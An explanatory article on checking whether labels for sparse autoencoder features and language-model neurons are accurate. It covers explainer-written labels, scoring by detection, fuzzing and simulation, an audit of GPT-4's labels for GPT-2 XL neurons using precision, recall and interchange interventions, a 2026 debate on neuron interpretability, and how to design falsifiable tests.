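# Testing sparse autoencoder feature labels with counterfactual inputs and causal interventions

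## What a feature label claims and how it is written

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because the raw activity is hard to read, whereas many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, strings of DNA or feminine pronouns. Usually a second language model, the explainer, reads passages on which a feature was active and writes a short description of what they share, which becomes the feature's label. A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one, so anyone who wants to monitor or amplify a feature mostly works from its label. But the label is a guess based on a few dozen passages, and it can be wrong in several ways.

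### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, and computes the next layer's vector from it. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

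Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one proposed cause, superposition, in which a model learns more features than a layer has dimensions. The model represents each feature with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active on any one token, because the overlapping combinations then seldom interfere with each other.

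An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector h and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The result, z, contains each feature's activation on that token, and most of these activations are zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the original vector. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature i. If the feature has activation 5, the decoder adds five times that column to the sum. The reconstruction error is h − h_hat, the part of h that the sum misses. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's constant from h before encoding, which changes only the constant in the first line.

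Training reduces both the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of z, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

This objective doesn't refer to concepts, so training produces only a numbered list of directions, and labels are added afterwards. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that quite different sparse dictionaries can score about equally well on the objective. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether a given feature is a unit of the model's own workings or one convenient way of dividing them up.

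### How the explainer writes a label

The practice began with neurons, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe those of an older model, GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and conceded that GPT-4 still did worse than people. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline that describes SAE features in a similar way.

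The labeling pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of text and records where each feature fires. It then cuts 32-token excerpts from those places, marks the activating tokens, and lists their activation strengths after each excerpt. The explainer receives a batch of these excerpts with instructions to describe briefly what the marked text has in common, ignore uninformative examples, and not list several possible explanations. These instructions keep labels short, but they also mean that a label leaves out other explanations that might fit the same excerpts.

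The worked example in the prompt shows how a label can claim more than the evidence supports. It gives three excerpts, with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." That label may be correct, but because all three excerpts are positive, they are also consistent with a feature that responds to idioms regardless of sentiment.

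The label depends a good deal on which excerpts the explainer model is given. For one feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, the explainer used the strongest activations to write a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given excerpts drawn at random from all activations, it wrote a wider label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. When Paulo and colleagues asked a judge model to pick out activating excerpts using each label, it was right 93% of the time with the wide label and 74% with the narrow one. For another feature, the strongest excerpts produced the better label, a clear one about food that scored 89%, while random excerpts produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, close to guessing. On average, labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activations scored slightly better than those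 based only on the strongest.

Recent pipelines combine top-activating excerpts with excerpts sampled from across the activation range. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is given up to ten top excerpts and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds documents on which the feature does not fire, to give the explainer some evidence of what does not activate it, and caps the label at 20 words. Some features have very few activating excerpts, or none. In the larger of the Gemma dictionaries, with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired in the ten million tokens they used.

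### How researchers score a label

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. A judge model receives the label and a text without its activations, then predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Simulation is slow because the judge must produce a number for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that simulation costs $4,700 per million features with a cheap judge, compared with $125 for two simpler tests of its own.

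One of these tests is detection, in which the judge reads the label and a handful of excerpts and says whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In the other test, fuzzing, some excerpts have the true activating tokens marked and others have randomly chosen tokens marked, and the judge decides which excerpts are marked correctly. A label can pass detection because it captures the general topic of a passage, so fuzzing is meant to check that it also identifies the right words.

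Both tests treat the label as a classifier, which can be too broad or too narrow. In EleutherAI's example, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case but produces many false positives, while "stop after don't" produces none but misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation penalizes overly broad labels only lightly, because a judge that marks every "stop" still gets a high correlation.

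Paulo and colleagues report median accuracies of about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection on Gemma features, compared with 0.51 for a random label, so the labels are informative. But the scores do not measure quite the same thing. Across 600 features, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with simulation, while detection had a correlation of only 0.44.

The larger weakness is in the silent excerpts. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so an excerpt drawn at random from the rest usually has nothing to do with the label and is as easy to rule out with an imprecise label as with a precise one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder excerpts, on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. A high score can also reflect structure that was there before the model learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders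 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments in which SAEs trained on language models with randomized weights earned label scores similar to those from trained models in several settings.

### Four claims in one label

A label is usually a noun phrase, such as "Arabic script", so the reader has to supply the verb: the feature detects Arabic script, promotes it, or is where the model represents it. The phrase can imply four separate claims, and Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script is a good example for distinguishing them.

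One claim is that the feature fires when the concept is present. Sensitivity measures this as the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature activates. The Arabic feature does not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. SAEs often split a concept across features like this, so the information may still be in the model when one feature does not fire.

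A second claim is that the feature fires only when the concept is present. Specificity is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature stays inactive. Bricken and colleagues use the term for a different quantity, the share of the feature's firings that land on the concept. For their Arabic feature, this share is 81% overall and 98% for activations above 5. The two measures differ greatly for rare concepts. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of their tokens, so specificity by the first definition must exceed 99.9%, even though about a fifth of the feature's firings fall outside Arabic. Before testing, researchers must decide what activation level counts as "active" and how many errors they will accept before rejecting a label.

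The third claim is that changing the feature changes what the model writes in the way the label implies. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the feature by setting it to zero while the model ran, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also gave the model a list of numerals, held the feature at its maximum, and reported that the model's continuation fitted the label.

For some features, a claim about the feature's effect on the output is the only one that makes sense. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on a mix of function words and punctuation, with no pattern the explainer could find, and that raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself". Paulo and colleagues found a similar one for words about reputation. Activating excerpts give a poor label for such features, but their effects can give a short, accurate one. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore distinguish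 input-oriented from output-oriented descriptions, and testers have to know which kind they are testing.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the feature to carry the concept, so that later computation that depends on the concept gets it from that feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests both ends of this range. In its observational mode, a label means that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and no others. In its intervention mode, a label means that the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept. GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 neurons did badly in both modes.

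### Encoded and used

A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, can be perfectly accurate even if no later layer uses that information. Joshi and colleagues list claiming that a model computes with a concept, when the evidence shows only that the concept can be decoded, among the common gaps between claims and evidence. SAE features have the same problem because SAEs are trained only on activations. The features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that don't affect the model's predictions, which is why Bricken and colleagues also ablated theirs.

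The natural remedy, changing the feature and watching the output, can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a toy example in which activations have three coordinates, and later layers add coordinates 2 and 3 and ignore coordinate 1. Input A has activation (2, 0, 1) and output 1, while input B has activation (0, 0, 0) and output 0, so the difference in output comes entirely from coordinate 3. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0). B's output rises to 1, the same as A's, even though coordinate 3 is still 0.

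The swap reproduced A's answer, which usually counts as success, but it did so through a route that the model does not use on its own. It left coordinate 3 unchanged, took its signal from a coordinate that nothing reads, and wrote that signal into one that is normally idle. The opposite error is also possible, because if a model carries a concept along two routes, removing one may change nothing even though the model was using it.

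### Changing the text, changing the feature

A tester can intervene on the input or on the feature itself. Suppose the tester changes the input by rewriting an Arabic sentence in Latin letters. If the feature then stops activating, something in the rewrite caused it to stop. The model's output will also change, but the rewrite affects the output through other paths in the model as well as through this feature, so the change shows little about what the feature contributes. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the text the same isolates that contribution, but doesn't show which texts activate the feature.

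Joshi and colleagues sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. The lowest rung is association, where certain activations occur along with refusal. The second is intervention, where a researcher alters the activations and the rate of refusal changes across a set of prompts. The top rung is the counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense, a claim about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

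"Counterfactual input" is a looser term for a text written or edited so that the label predicts a specific change in the feature's activation. Running the model on this text is an intervention on the text. A strict counterfactual in Pearl's sense requires a model of what stays fixed when one number changes, so rerunning the same prompt with that number altered is not enough by itself. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when swapping activations inside a transformer meets this requirement.

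Detection, fuzzing and simulation all sit on the lowest rung. They bear on when a feature fires, and have no bearing on what it does. Lamsiyah and colleagues' grading of evidence, read together with the ladder, gives each of the four claims its own requirement:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires when the concept is present | New texts containing the concept, in wordings the explainer did not see | Association; intervention on the text if the tester adds the concept by editing |
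| It fires only then | New texts without the concept, especially ones that resemble activating text | Association; intervention on the text if the tester removes the concept by editing |
| Changing it changes the output accordingly | Ablation or amplification, compared with equally large changes in other directions | Intervention on the feature |
| The model uses it to carry the concept | Swaps between inputs that differ in the concept, with checks for idle and alternative routes | Intervention on the feature; a strict counterfactual for claims about a single prompt |

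Published work often does not distinguish between these. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without causal meaning. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

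## An audit of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons

In an early study of neurons rather than SAE features, Huang and colleagues tested labels both by choosing texts and by changing values inside the model. The labels came from Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019, and had scored each label by simulation. Huang and colleagues found that even neurons with very high-scoring labels did not activate on about a third of the words their labels named. They also swapped neuron values between two inputs to change the model's answer, and found that choosing the neurons by label mostly worked no better than choosing them at random.

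These results are about neurons in one model, and labels for SAE features might do better or worse. But the procedure needs only a unit with an activation and a label, so it works on SAE features too.

### Counting when a neuron fires

A label like "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to years, but a language model receives only strings of text. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a label as standing for the set of all strings that express the concept. This set is infinite, since it includes "the year before 2002" as well as "2001", so they test a finite sample. The sample could be the four years written as numbers, plus some strings that the label excludes, such as "pizza" and "$5.75". The label holds on this sample if the neuron's activation is above zero on all four years and on none of the excluded strings.

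If the neuron stays silent on "2001", Huang and colleagues count a Type I error. If it fires on "pizza", they count a Type II error. They summarize the two kinds of error with two ratios:

precision = (strings in the set on which the neuron fires) / (all strings in the set)

recall = (strings in the set on which the neuron fires) / (all strings on which the neuron fires)

The names make sense if one thinks of the label as a prediction about the neuron. Precision here is the same as sensitivity. Recall, which Bricken and colleagues called specificity, is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers. Suppose the neuron fires on "2000", "2002" and "$5.75" but none of the other strings. The label's precision is then 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.57.

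About 1,700 of the labels, for the top-scoring 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues took a score above 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of what strongly activates the neuron. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these labels at random.

They needed two sets of sentences for each label. To check whether the neuron failed to fire on text that fit the label, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit and then write a sentence around each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", the list included "grateful", "vital" and "ignore". To check whether the neuron also fired on text that didn't fit the label, they searched a large corpus for strings on which it fired, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which of the strings fit. Given the label "color-related words"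 and strings including "hawaii", "narrow", "green" and "silver", GPT-3.5 picked only the colors.

Using one language model to check another's labels can introduce errors, so Huang and colleagues also inspected the sentences by hand. Over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For those labels, they used a simple pattern-matching program to determine which strings fit. They removed wrong and ambiguous sentences from the test.

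The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, more than a third of the words a label covered did not activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron fell outside the label. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the labels had some value, but 0.56 is low for labels that were among the most confident in the collection. Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

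The test counts any activation above zero as firing, which may be too strict for a neuron that fires strongly only on its concept and faintly on many other things. Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each neuron's activation, which in effect lets the cutoff move, and F1 rose only to 0.60. This suggests that the choice of cutoff explains little of the failure, although the probe was not trained to maximize F1.

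They also trained probes on groups of neurons, choosing for each label the neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning. With 16 neurons, F1 reached 0.73. But probes on 16 neurons chosen at random from a layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by label made the probes only slightly better at detecting the concept.

### What the errors look like

Some of the individual mistakes suggest a better label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them. The days on which it did not fire had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to depend on a grammatical context that days of the week often share with internet platforms, but the explainer's label covered only the days.

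Other neurons fired on the opposite of what their labels named. For a neuron with the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one describing a pandemic's impact on the economy as negligible and another describing it as drastic. The neuron's activations were distributed similarly on both kinds of adjective. They inspected 100 labels with Type II errors by hand and found this pattern in at least six, including a label about the word "below" for a neuron that fired on "above".

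These cases are a minority. In most Type II errors, the neuron fired on texts that were unrelated to the label but shared a different coherent concept. Huang and colleagues took this as support for superposition and as a reason to doubt that single neurons are the right unit to label.

### Why a high score can hide a false label

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a tester can't use that score to pick out the reliable labels among the highest-scoring ones. The score could still be useful across all neurons, because these 300 labels all have simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range.

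Huang and colleagues explain how a label can score well and still be wrong with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of this label is false. The simulation score came from ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random from the corpus. In the top excerpts the neuron fires on "2000", exactly as the label implies. Barring coincidence, the mistake can only come to light if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts, where the judge model would predict an activation that isn't there. If a share p of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the probability of that is

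1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p

If 0.1% of texts contain the word, then p = 0.001 and the probability that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. In 99.5% of cases, nothing in the sample contradicts the label, so the label can get a perfect score. The tester would need about 693 random excerpts instead of five for an even chance of seeing "2001" at least once.

Writing test sentences from the label instead of sampling them from the corpus solves this problem. If the tester writes one sentence for each string the label covers, "2001" appears in half of the sentences, no matter how rare it is in ordinary text. The neuron does not activate on that half, so precision is 0.5.

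The opposite error can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose the neuron also fires, a little less strongly, on some rare word that the label does not mention. The top excerpts omit that word because others activate the neuron more strongly, and five random excerpts will almost never include it. Huang and colleagues' search for everything that activates the neuron is much more likely to find it.

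### Swapping a neuron's value between inputs

Even if a label perfectly matched when a neuron fires, the model might not use that neuron for anything. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues look for a task whose right answer depends on the labelled concept. Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with Y + 1. They require the model to solve the task without any intervention, since otherwise a failed test might reflect the model's own mistakes.

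The test, an interchange intervention, uses two versions of the prompt, a source and a base. Suppose that the source is "The year after 2000 is" and the base is "The year after 2023 is". The tester first runs the source and records the neuron's activation, z, at a chosen token. The tester then runs the base as usual, except that the neuron is held at z. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001, just as it did on the source. If it answers 2024, or anything else, the intervention has failed. In symbols, a success means that

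output(base, with the neuron set to z) = output(source)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of input pairs for which this equality holds. If the label is read as a causal claim, the equality should hold for every pair.

Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six common concepts, which together cover about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total.

| Concept | Share of labels | Tasks |
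|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometers; judging which of two years came later |
| Verbs | 9% | Putting a verb into the past tense; telling transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming the city where a landmark stands |
| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming the office a person held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a verb's tense; naming the next day of the week |
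| Plural endings | 0.1% | Choosing a verb to fit a plural noun; choosing a pronoun to fit it |

For each task, they filled the template with at least 30 different strings, confirmed that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and formed 256 base-source pairs. They swapped values at the tokens of the string, such as the year, in the first 24 layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. This choice of tokens follows earlier findings about where a transformer processes such information at different depths.

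Huang and colleagues also swapped many neurons at once, because a concept may be spread over a group. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. Swapping enough neurons will eventually carry over the source's answer however they are chosen, so a high accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. They therefore compared GPT-4's ranking with a random one and with one based on measured activations, which put highest the neurons that had high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens in the test inputs.

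On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels did about as well as choosing them at random, so the labels would have been little help to someone who wanted to edit how the model handles locations or verbs. The labels beat the random ranking only on numbers, where they still fell far short of the ranking by activation.

The ranking by activation did far better than both. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely tied to a concept accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So some neurons in the layer mattered more than others for the task, and a tester could find them by looking at when they fired. GPT-4's labels are also meant to describe when neurons fire, but they mostly failed to identify these neurons.

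### How far the null result reaches

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the way the neuron's label implied. The labels could still be right about what activates each neuron. Suppose ten neurons all respond to the year in the prompt, and later layers add up their contributions. Swapping one leaves the other nine at their base-input values, so the answer may well stay the same even if all ten labels are accurate.

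The experiments also support this, since accuracy rose as Huang and colleagues swapped more neurons. In the middle and later layers, interventions had no effect until they covered several consecutive layers together. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly reports that one usually has to change many neurons to make a newer model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

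Shone and Dunlap also describe a neuron whose label omits its effect. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. If a tester built a task from that description, the swap could easily fail, because the task depends on the neuron's effect, which the description doesn't cover.

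The fact that neurons act in groups is only a partial defense of GPT-4's labels, because the three rankings were compared at equal group sizes and the ranking by activation found groups that worked. A fairer defense is that Huang and colleagues had to merge labels into broad concepts. They counted both "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" as labels about numbers, but a neuron that responds only to two-digit numbers contributes little to a task that compares years. The ranking by activation avoided this problem because it used activations on the test inputs themselves.

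The audit also covers only one model, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending the results directly to other architectures. The twelve tasks leave 73% of the labels without any causal test. Many labels are so vague that someone had to interpret them before testing them. And because GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences for the precision test, the score for a neuron that needs a particular context, like the one that fires on days after "on", depends on how often those sentences included that context.

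### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-authored the 2023 labels with Bills and colleagues and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than those labels had made them seem. He had returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. According to the Hindustan Times, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The article doesn't describe how he judged them, so the figure is hard to compare with an F1 score or an interchange intervention accuracy.

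In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues more broadly that most apparently polysemantic neurons have one main job from which related offshoots grew during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that is typical, a neuron can look like an arbitrary mixture because the observer has not yet found what connects its inputs.

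The essay's main numbers for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model than GPT-2 XL. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He advises against relying on the exact share, which depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing.

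For comparison, he says that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons, more than the 1,700 high-scoring ones from which Huang and colleagues sampled. According to the newsletter thezvi, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The model, the tools and the way of judging a neuron all changed between the two.

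Even if the 70% figure is right, it doesn't contradict the audit. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels were true, whereas Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have a main meaning that some label could capture. The neuron labeled "small or minor changes" might have such a meaning despite its bad label, since "the size of a change" would cover both the small and the large changes on which it fired. Huang and colleagues would disagree with Cammarata about the more common errors, in which a neuron fired on texts unrelated to its label, because they read these as signs of several concepts in one neuron. To settle such a case, someone would have to propose a unifying label and test it on new inputs.

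*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports tests of this sort. It studies another newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results bear on his general claim but not directly on the 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model that read the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, measured against random text. This is a lenient test, because even an imprecise description can rule out most random text.

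Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is harder to pass. They switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that the judge had predicted from the description alone. At high activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could in principle be undone. The result links the description to something the model uses, and Huang and colleagues had no comparable evidence for GPT-4's labels. In another test, text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, but not that the neuron responds to everything the description covers.

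Tigges and colleagues also found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If that held in GPT-2 XL, a label that described only strong activations would miss little of a neuron's influence. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its neurons, while GPT-2 XL uses all of its neurons on every token. Google's Gemma 3 models also use all their neurons on every token, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same limit on loss required keeping 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons.

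Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His worry is reasonable because almost any set of inputs has something in common if the description is broad enough.

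The description in Cammarata's best-known example does at least exclude some inputs. A neuron in an image model had long seemed to respond to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now describes it as a detector of pointed shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Nanda's other concern would remain even if every such description proved correct. He expects that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, since a neuron for pointed objects could have quite a different role when it fires together with others.

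## Turning a label into predictions that can fail

Cammarata's description of a neuron as a detector of pointed shapes can be tested because it excludes some inputs. Strong firing on a snail's shell, for example, would count against it. Many labels from explainer models don't exclude anything that definite. Before generating any texts, the tester therefore has to write down which cases the label includes and excludes, where in a text the feature should fire, how to combine its activations across a text into one number, what activation counts as firing, and what result would count as failure. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the activations can interpret almost any result as a success.

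### Rewriting a vague label

One of GPT-4's labels for a GPT-2 XL neuron is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron doesn't activate on a question mark, it is unclear whether this contradicts the label, as Huang and colleagues point out, because "specifically periods" might restrict the claim to periods or only name the most common case. The tester can write out each reading and test it as a separate label. It also helps to test a simpler rival that would fit the same excerpts, such as "any period".

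| Marked character | Only periods that end a sentence | Any mark that ends a sentence | Any period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period in "She left." | Active | Active | Active |
| The question mark in "Did she leave?" | Silent | Active | Silent |
| The point in "It weighs 3.5 kilos" | Silent | Silent | Active |

The first row can't separate the three readings, and top-activating excerpts may contain little else. The other two rows can.

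The phrase "related to" is a bigger problem, and it appears in over 30% of GPT-4's labels. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover Italian food, pizza ingredients, or both. A testable version would be "the word 'pizza' and the names of its usual ingredients, such as mozzarella, but not other Italian dishes, such as risotto". Another label, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", could refer to spelling or to prefixes that negate a word. The tester has to decide which, because "anchor" fits only the spelling reading and "unhappy" fits only the negation reading.

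The tester has to put numbers on hedges like "mostly". For "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", they might predict that the neuron fires on at least 80% of years from those decades and at most 20% of other years. The choice of figures is a matter of judgment, but without any figures, every pattern of firing on years fits the label.

SAE labels have similar problems. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that they tend to be too broad and to not account for features with several meanings, and proposes a more structured form of label. Huang and colleagues would consider replacing natural language with a formalism such as a programming language. This suits the punctuation label, since a short program can find most sentence-ending periods, but it is hard to see how a program would decide whether a sentence expresses gratitude. For labels like that, the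 tester needs written examples of borderline cases and a person or judge model to apply them. Whoever discards ambiguous texts should not see the activations first, because they would be more likely to call a text ambiguous when the label's prediction failed on it.

### Position, pooling and threshold

A feature has a separate activation on every token, so the prediction must say which token to read. Some features fire just before the token that expresses the concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how to check SAE features, associates each feature with the next token that is most overrepresented after it fires. If a feature fires on "New" when "York" is about to follow, a test that reads only "York" will miss it every time.

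Predictions about a feature's effects also depend on token position. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a probe reading only the last token of a prompt predicts no change from ablating a feature that never fires on that token. The feature may still influence the answer from an earlier token.

When a phrase covers several tokens, Huang and colleagues take the highest activation among them, a step known as max pooling. Pooling over the whole text is easier, since the tester doesn't have to locate the phrase, but it gives the feature more chances to fire by accident. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of unrelated tokens, independently of one another. The probability that it fires somewhere in a text of n unrelated tokens is

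1 − 0.999^n

which is 2% for 20 tokens and 39% for 500. The same feature looks specific in sentences and unspecific in documents. Matching and non-matching texts should therefore have similar lengths, or length alone can produce a difference between them.

The threshold for counting a feature as firing involves a similar trade-off. A threshold of zero counts every faint activation, while a higher one removes false firings but misses weak responses to the concept. Some researchers instead count only the top few percent of a feature's activations. Any of these can be reasonable if it is clear from the label which one applies, since "fires strongly only on Arabic script" is a different claim from "fires only on Arabic script". A tester who needs data to choose the threshold should use texts that are then excluded from the test.

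### The four possible outcomes

With these choices made, every test text falls into one of four cells.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | a: hit | b: miss |
| Concept absent | c: false firing | d: correct silence |

The ratios that testers report all come from these four counts:

sensitivity = a / (a + b)

specificity = d / (c + d)

share of firings on the concept = a / (a + c)

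Huang and colleagues treat the label as the predictor, so they call a / (a + b) precision. Researchers who treat the feature as a detector of the concept call the same ratio sensitivity or recall, and use "precision" for a / (a + c). A reader who sees a precision of 0.9 has to check which ratio the paper uses.

A label can score perfectly on either ratio and still be wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that fires on the three pets in a set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

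| Label | Sensitivity, a / (a + b) | Share of firings, a / (a + c) | Overlap, a / (a + b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a feature that fires on pets, the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" can match "pet" on sensitivity, and the broader label "animal" can match it on the share of firings that fit the label. The overlap (intersection over union) is highest for "pet".

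Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks on scoring methods. One randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow, and the other adds labels, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, five passed both checks: F1, overlap, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which is how Bills and colleagues computed their simulation scores. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a score that falls with errors this large may not fall with subtler ones.

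### How many texts are enough

Suppose the feature fires on all 20 of 20 matching texts. Its sensitivity could still be well below 100%, because a feature that misses one case in ten would get through 20 texts without a miss about 12% of the time. To find a lower bound with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the sensitivity s at which 20 hits in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

s^20 = 0.05, so s = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

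The perfect result therefore supports a sensitivity of at least 86%. With one miss in 20, the bound falls to 78%. The tester needs 59 hits without a miss to support a sensitivity of at least 95%, and 299 to support at least 99%.

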